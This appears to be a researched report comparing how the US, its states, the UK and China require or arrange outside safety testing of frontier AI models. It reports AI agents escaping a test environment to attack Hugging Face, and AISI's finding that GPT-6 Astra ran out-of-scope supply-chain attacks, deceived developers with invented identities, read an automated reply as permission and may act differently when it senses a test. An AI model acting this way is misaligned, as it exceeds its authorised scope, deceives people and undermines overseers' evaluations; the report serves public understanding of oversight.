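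The most disputed part of the draft would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By 17 September, none of the bills from the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and that a combined bill would be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

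## What do US states require?

Illinois is the only US state that requires a frontier developer to hire an outsider to check its safety work. The outsider audits the company's compliance with the law but does not have to attack the model. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California now has laws on who may work as an AI auditor, but they do not require developers to hire one.

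### The audit that Newsom vetoed

California's Senate Bill 1047 left model testing to developers. The bill required them to assess, before releasing a model, whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but the bill gave no outsider the right to do so.

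From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have used unredacted documents to examine whether the developer had met its duties under the bill, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even if the auditor ran no tests, it could hardly have checked this without judging whether the developer's tests supported its decision to release the model. The attorney general could have demanded the full report and sought fines from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the findings.

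Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, because it also focuses on the largest developers.

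### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*), but it does not require an audit. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing the model. A company that used no outside evaluators could presumably say so and still comply.

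New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025. Its duties are very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and report to state officials on catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents.

Accounts differ on whether New York also requires an outside audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that a developer needs a single independent audit once it is large enough to fall under the law. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. The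 law firms are probably right, since they compared the statutes directly. The news report may describe an earlier version of the New York bill.

Without an audit, officials in both states depend heavily on what developers tell them. Akerman, another law firm, noted that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework.

### Which companies Illinois covers

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

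The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties, including an audit, only to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with little revenue could train an equally powerful model and avoid the audit, but it would still have to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents.

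From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

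The framework must also set out the company's approach to having outsiders assess catastrophic risks and check how well its safeguards work. This may not require the company to use third parties, since it could argue that it complies by explaining why its own staff do the work. However, its report on each new model must summarise the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved, so readers would at least learn if none had taken part.

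Under the Act, a developer can also bring in outside testers before release without first publishing the report, because giving a third party access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit requirement also starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The developer must then hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

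Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can make them read the documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The auditors must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles state officials only to the redacted version, whereas California's vetoed bill would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report.

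Under the audit clause, the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and need not attack the model or even use it. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside teams will each spend a month trying to break the model's biological safeguards before every release. The auditor would look for the contracts, dates and reports, and would have to record a material deviation if one team had worked for only a week. If a rival promised a day of internal testing and did it, the auditor could report full compliance, even though the rival's model might be more dangerous.

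Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and acknowledged this limit. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants the next step to be more outside evaluation of the risks themselves, including judgements on when a model is ready for release.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. The White House Accord's outside check uses a similar standard, but in Illinois the attorney general can enforce it. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company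 large enough to need the audit, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

### Why OpenAI supported the Illinois bill

OpenAI opposed California's 2024 bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was well placed to lead because it had the resources, expertise and institutions. But she said that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

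This explanation is credible because matching laws are cheaper for a company to follow than conflicting ones. The Illinois bill also required less of developers than SB 1047. It did not forbid them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and its penalties were much lower. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million.

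### Who can be an AI auditor in California?

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that each put the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes its technology department, in charge of vetting the people who check AI companies.

Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The companion law, SB 813, defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the agency information about themselves, pay a fee, follow rules on independence and sign their reports. Members of the public can report misconduct, and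 the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements.

Legislators weakened the independence rules for auditors before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the company soon after signing the report.

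Registration does not show that an auditor knows how to test a language model. SB 813 creates a separate status, "independent verification organization", for organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for choosing them. Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The organisations can charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The agency must also consider whether the organisations are free from those companies' control, and develop procedures for suspending any that have serious conflicts of interest or do poor work.

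Such an organisation could run adversarial tests, since its work concerns the risk the model poses. However, SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire one. A company might do so to protect itself in court. In a lawsuit over harm done by an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law omits the commission and instructs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

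Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, was more enthusiastic. He said in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". But the federal FRONTIER Act would make developers submit to licensed assessors, which California has not required.

None of the state measures in the table requires an outsider to attack a model.

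| Measure | Outcome | Role of outsiders | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Annual audit of compliance | Would have been, from January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | The developer discloses any part they played | Disclosure only |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, late 2025 | No independent audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Annual audit of compliance | Yes, from January 2028 |
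| California AB 1405 | Signed, September 2026 | Auditors must register before checking compliance with state law | Registration only, from January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Signed, September 2026 | Approved organisations assess risks for companies that hire them | No |

### Objections to the state laws

A critic of the 2025 version of AB 1405 warned that coordinating responsibilities could make the bill more expensive to implement, according to a California Legislature analysis. Illinois limits the burden by requiring audits only from companies with large revenues. SB 813 instructs the agency to avoid duplication where feasible, for instance by accepting audits companies have already obtained under similar rules.

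A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem. The EU code makes an exception for developers that search properly and find nobody suitable. Illinois does not, so a developer that failed to find an auditor would risk a penalty. But checking compliance takes less specialised skill than attacking a model, and few companies are large enough to need the audit.

A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. California's criteria could eventually help, but they aren't due until the day the Illinois audit requirement starts, so the first Illinois auditors may have to begin without them.

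Large developers also worried about inconsistent state laws. So far, the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough that DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard for transparency. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The main difference between the laws is Illinois's audit requirement, which a developer can presumably meet without breaking the other two states' rules.

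Congress could still override all three. In 2025 it considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the proposal failed that July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opposed it, arguing that AI was changing quickly and states could respond flexibly, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 revived the idea with a three-year limit.

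The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act might meet that condition. This clause could not preserve the Illinois audit requirement if Congress overrode state law.

### California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His office alleges that the company knew the models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision and in an environment they could escape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is asking the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California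 sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Other laboratories' agents have also broken into outside systems during tests, but that does not show whether OpenAI took enough care.

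Bonta bases his case on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which are not specific to AI. If he wins, a judge could tell a developer how to contain its models during internal tests. The Illinois Act works less directly, by requiring a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. From 2028, an auditor will have to check whether the developer followed that part of its framework too.

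## What can the United Kingdom's public institute do without legal powers?

No British law obliges a developer to let the state test a language model, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that it had tested more than 30 by April 2026. AISI's staff can attack a model before release and tell the developer, ministers and the public what they found, but they cannot require a developer to give them access, fix a model or delay a release. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting them test it first.

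### From a summit promise to a testing body

The foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", because progress had surprised even the people responsible for it. The government first set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team of specialists, then made it a permanent institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

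The summit also produced a promise that the institute still depends on. Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons science committee, described it as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. The only penalty available was bad publicity, and according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*, his committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models.

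A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added little to Britain's position. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers should consider, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluations, such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies those governments consider suitable. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is that of the United States, so the commitments gave Britain no claim of its own on their models.

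At Seoul, governments also agreed to link their new institutes in an international network. The British and American institutes had the most to share, and Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* dates their first joint tests, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, to late 2024. Each institute ran its own tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. Running two sets of tests makes it less likely that a badly designed test will mislead everybody. Sharing test results also has risks, since a detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help an attacker or a rival developer.

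When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it told the staff to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. In a letter that month, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". AISI's later work on models that exceed their instructions fits this remit, which is wider than the focus on human enemies that the word "Security" in the new name suggests.

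Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the technology department in July 2026 and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In October the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute needs money to compete for staff. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Few other public bodies employ people who have helped run the laboratories they test.

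### How AISI tests a model's hacking ability

In a capability test, AISI's staff have the model attempt a task many times and read the transcripts before they report to the developer. The model is sometimes already on sale when they publish the results.

Much of the work in testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is building the target. Short hacking exercises test one skill at a time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could solve 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could solve before April 2025. A real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines, so the AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on it in 3 of 10 attempts.

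A month later, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In the meantime, the developer had only continued to train the same model. A test before release can therefore go out of date within weeks, and the institute can repeat it only if the developer keeps supplying new versions.

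AISI had planted a route through its earlier simulated networks for an attacker to find. With help from the American security company SpecterOps, it then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a better-defended network with no planted route. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research department's computers.

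AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed on its hardened cyber range. In December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

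The test was easier than AISI had intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network directly, so they began as if they had already got past the outer defences. The network also had automatic protection but no security team watching it, and AISI had turned off some of the Windows defences because they did not work well in the simulation. These conditions make the result poor evidence that a model could break into a well-run company from outside. They do much less to explain the gap between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start.

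### An attack that nobody requested

In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI examined a different question, whether the model would stay within the limits of its task. The testers gave it a security exercise inside a simulation and watched for attacks on software outside the exercise, particularly supply chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that many other programs rely on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would normally block such activity, were off.

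Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the model's runs included a completed supply chain attack. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

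The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply from the testers' system told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. The vague wording may therefore account for some of the 29.2%. The rewritten instructions give better evidence because they left less room for misunderstanding.

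According to AISI, the study's main limitation is that the model may also have detected that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently as a result. It might attack more freely if it treats nothing as real, or behave better than usual if it treats the situation as a possible test. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

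### What a public tester adds

AISI can run the same test on competitors' models, which helps when a company makes a dramatic claim. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber benchmarks.

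AISI's results support part of each side's case. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, but within about a month GPT-5.5 had matched the original Mythos Preview's score by finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither company could have shown this as convincingly with its own tests, because each would have been judging a competitor.

The September report made a similar contribution. In July, OpenAI's agents had left a test and attacked a real company. One incident is not enough to establish whether such behaviour is common or whether newer models are more prone to it. AISI based its method on information from earlier incidents and measured how often the behaviour occurred in three models in succession. It acknowledged that this approach cannot find kinds of failure that have not happened before.

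AISI can also measure change across the industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Protection still varied between companies, so a customer cannot assume that every new model improved as much.

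The government can use these findings to warn people who have no dealings with the developer. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told company leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking work that once required rare expertise. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

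### How AISI lost access in September 2026

The first warning came in June, when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, issued an export control order telling Anthropic to suspend access to its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that Anthropic shut out all its customers because sorting them by nationality was difficult. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had seen both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the order's wording was broad enough to cover AISI's British staff.

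On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. It had let American organisations, but not AISI, test the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

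De Zoete gave AISI's account in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. By his account, the exclusion was not specific to AISI, but it still meant that the institute could not test the model. He added that AISI still spoke with Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

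Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official explained that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

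If the report is right, AISI needs permission from both the developer and the developer's government. Anthropic had promised to work with the American government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners, including foreign ones, so the obstacle may not have been unwillingness on Anthropic's part.

The dispute eased in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. AISI's December results included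 GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI, at least, has continued to cooperate.

On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his parliamentary committee, and had then proposed a date when its members would be away. Accountability to elected politicians is one advantage a public tester should have over a private one, but it depends on the institute meeting with them.

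### Would legal powers help?

The case for legislation is clearest when AISI and a developer disagree over results. Suppose AISI finds that a new model gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon, and the developer considers the risk acceptable. AISI can advise the company to wait, but the company can still release the model. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points to this gap to reject the argument that Britain needs no regulator because it has AISI. In *Safety first?*, written just before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had already called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. It also wanted AISI to work with the relevant sector regulators to test how models behave in particular settings.

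Supporters of new powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make AISI the regulator. In November 2026, a Commons committee recommended a separate regulator, with AISI providing technical evidence. That regulator could delay or ban a release and pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

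The committee's design is probably better for testing, because a company that now shares unprotected models and known weaknesses with AISI would have reason to be more guarded if the same people could fine it. But a separate regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand AISI's evidence, and Britain already struggles to recruit such experts for one institute.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, one reason for caution is that safety standards and the science behind them are still immature. People therefore disagree about whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. The Zero Energy test illustrates this problem. AISI's experts wrongly expected every model of 2026 to fail it, and they misconfigured part of it. If a law had allowed the release only of models that failed the test, it would have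 relied on both mistakes. However, the power to demand access to a model does not require a pass mark, so this is a stronger argument against fixed thresholds than against compulsory testing.

Geography is a harder problem because most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help against a developer that wanted British customers but refused British testers. That condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, a British order to hand it over would force the company to either break American law or give up the British market.

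### What the government has promised

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 at first accepted the case for legislation. In its reply to the Commons science committee, it promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statutory footing establishes a body permanently in law, but does not by itself let it demand anything from a company.

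Ministers later became less definite. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with a chatbot that gives medical advice, and a financial regulator with one that recommends investments. Neither would have an obvious reason to examine a general-purpose model before its release, when nobody has yet put it to a particular use.

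By July 2026 Narayan was telling MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October, after the summer's incidents, the government announced plans to amend legislation and improve its response to AI security threats.

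At the end of November Burnham told senior MPs that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check whether developers are managing their risks. AISI is to publish proposals for the international standards. Such an agreement could cover developers based abroad better than a British statute could, if the United States signed it. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he has meanwhile asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

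## How do China, Singapore, Japan and South Korea divide the work?

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must let the state test it first. None of the other three governments requires this. Singapore has matched companies with private testing firms, Japan publishes advice, and South Korea makes developers of very large models assess the risks themselves.

### Which services China's regulator must approve

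China's rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers almost any chatbot or image generator that the public can use, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an analysis by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company generally does not need approval for a chatbot that only its own employees can use.

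China has two procedures, filing and registration. A company that trains its own model, or runs an open model that nobody has yet submitted, must file it with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company that only connects its product to a model already on file registers with a local office, which is a lighter procedure. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a registered company does not normally have to file because it writes prompts or adds a library of company documents. Retraining the model can require a filing, but the authorities have not published how much retraining it takes.

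China had 346 filings at the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, plus 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Britain's institute has tested far fewer models, but most of the Chinese checks are of a different kind.

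### The test a company gives itself

In China, the company first assesses the safety of its own service. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by National Technical Committee 260, which is responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, lets the company use its own staff or hire an outside agency. The assessors mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attach evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legality must all sign the report. In *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise reports that industry insiders said hardly any company had hired an agency.

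The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on the 2024 document, took effect on 1 November 2025. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it, as did some of the companies that take the test, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", from promoting terrorism to harming the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other groups cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The company writes its own questions and updates them at least once a month.

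| What the company tests | Minimum number of questions it must write | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500, on core values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers when it should | 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

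These figures are the same as in the 2024 document. They give China a measurable pass mark for safeguards, which none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had set for itself.

The pass mark is crude, however. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs only 50 questions, or 2.5% of the smallest permitted set. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism and still score well above 90% if it did well on the rest. All failures also count equally, so an insult to a profession lowers the score as much as an incitement to violence.

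The last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. It also means that a model has to answer most questions about China's political system without harming the national image.

Bit Wise, writing about a May 2024 draft, objects that these are plain questions and answers, with no requirement to try to trick the model. A chatbot might refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests when asked directly, then describe them to a user who claims to be studying foreign misinformation. The final standard suggests that developers train and retest their models with questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which is closer to adversarial testing. But this is only one example of a suitable measure, and the pass marks do not depend on it.

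The 2024 document also told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological weapons. It set no test for any of this, and the May 2024 draft of the national standard removed the passage. The list of 31 risks in the final version does not mention such weapons or loss of human control.

### What the regulator tests

The company sends its results and test questions to the authorities and gives provincial officials accounts to try the service before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC passes this work to outside agencies, but nobody named the agencies. Reports differ on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing.

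The CAC does not publish the questions it asks. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the content of the answers to be the main concern. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials tested models on political topics and on President Xi Jinping. One company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork.

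Companies prepare for a stricter test than the written standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the standard's 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%, because provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. Consultants quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a filing, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. One expected the official review to take about four months.

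Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang noted lawyers' observations that many companies only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the evidence from the lawyers better, at least for public chatbots. A company that cannot satisfy the officials does not formally fail, but it cannot launch, and the CAC publishes only successful filings.

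On paper, this is the strongest form of public testing among the countries discussed so far, since officials see a model before the public does and can keep it off the market. They use that power partly for censorship. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2024 document from National Technical Committee 260, notes that some of the listed risks, such as copyright infringement, are common to all countries, while the guidance on questions about Chinese politics and history reflects a tightly censored internet. A public tester can be independent of the developer and still have an interest in what the model says. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model for giving dangerous medical advice or for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

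### What changed in China in 2026

Enforcement became stricter. In April the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, with unfiled services among its first targets. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, for missing filings and many other kinds of violation. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that app stores must now check a service's compliance before listing it, and that AI companions with at least a million registered users need a separate security assessment.

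Chinese authorities also began paying more attention to the dangers that dominate the debate in Britain and the United States. In May they named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China is drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. It also reports that China relies on developers' duties, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

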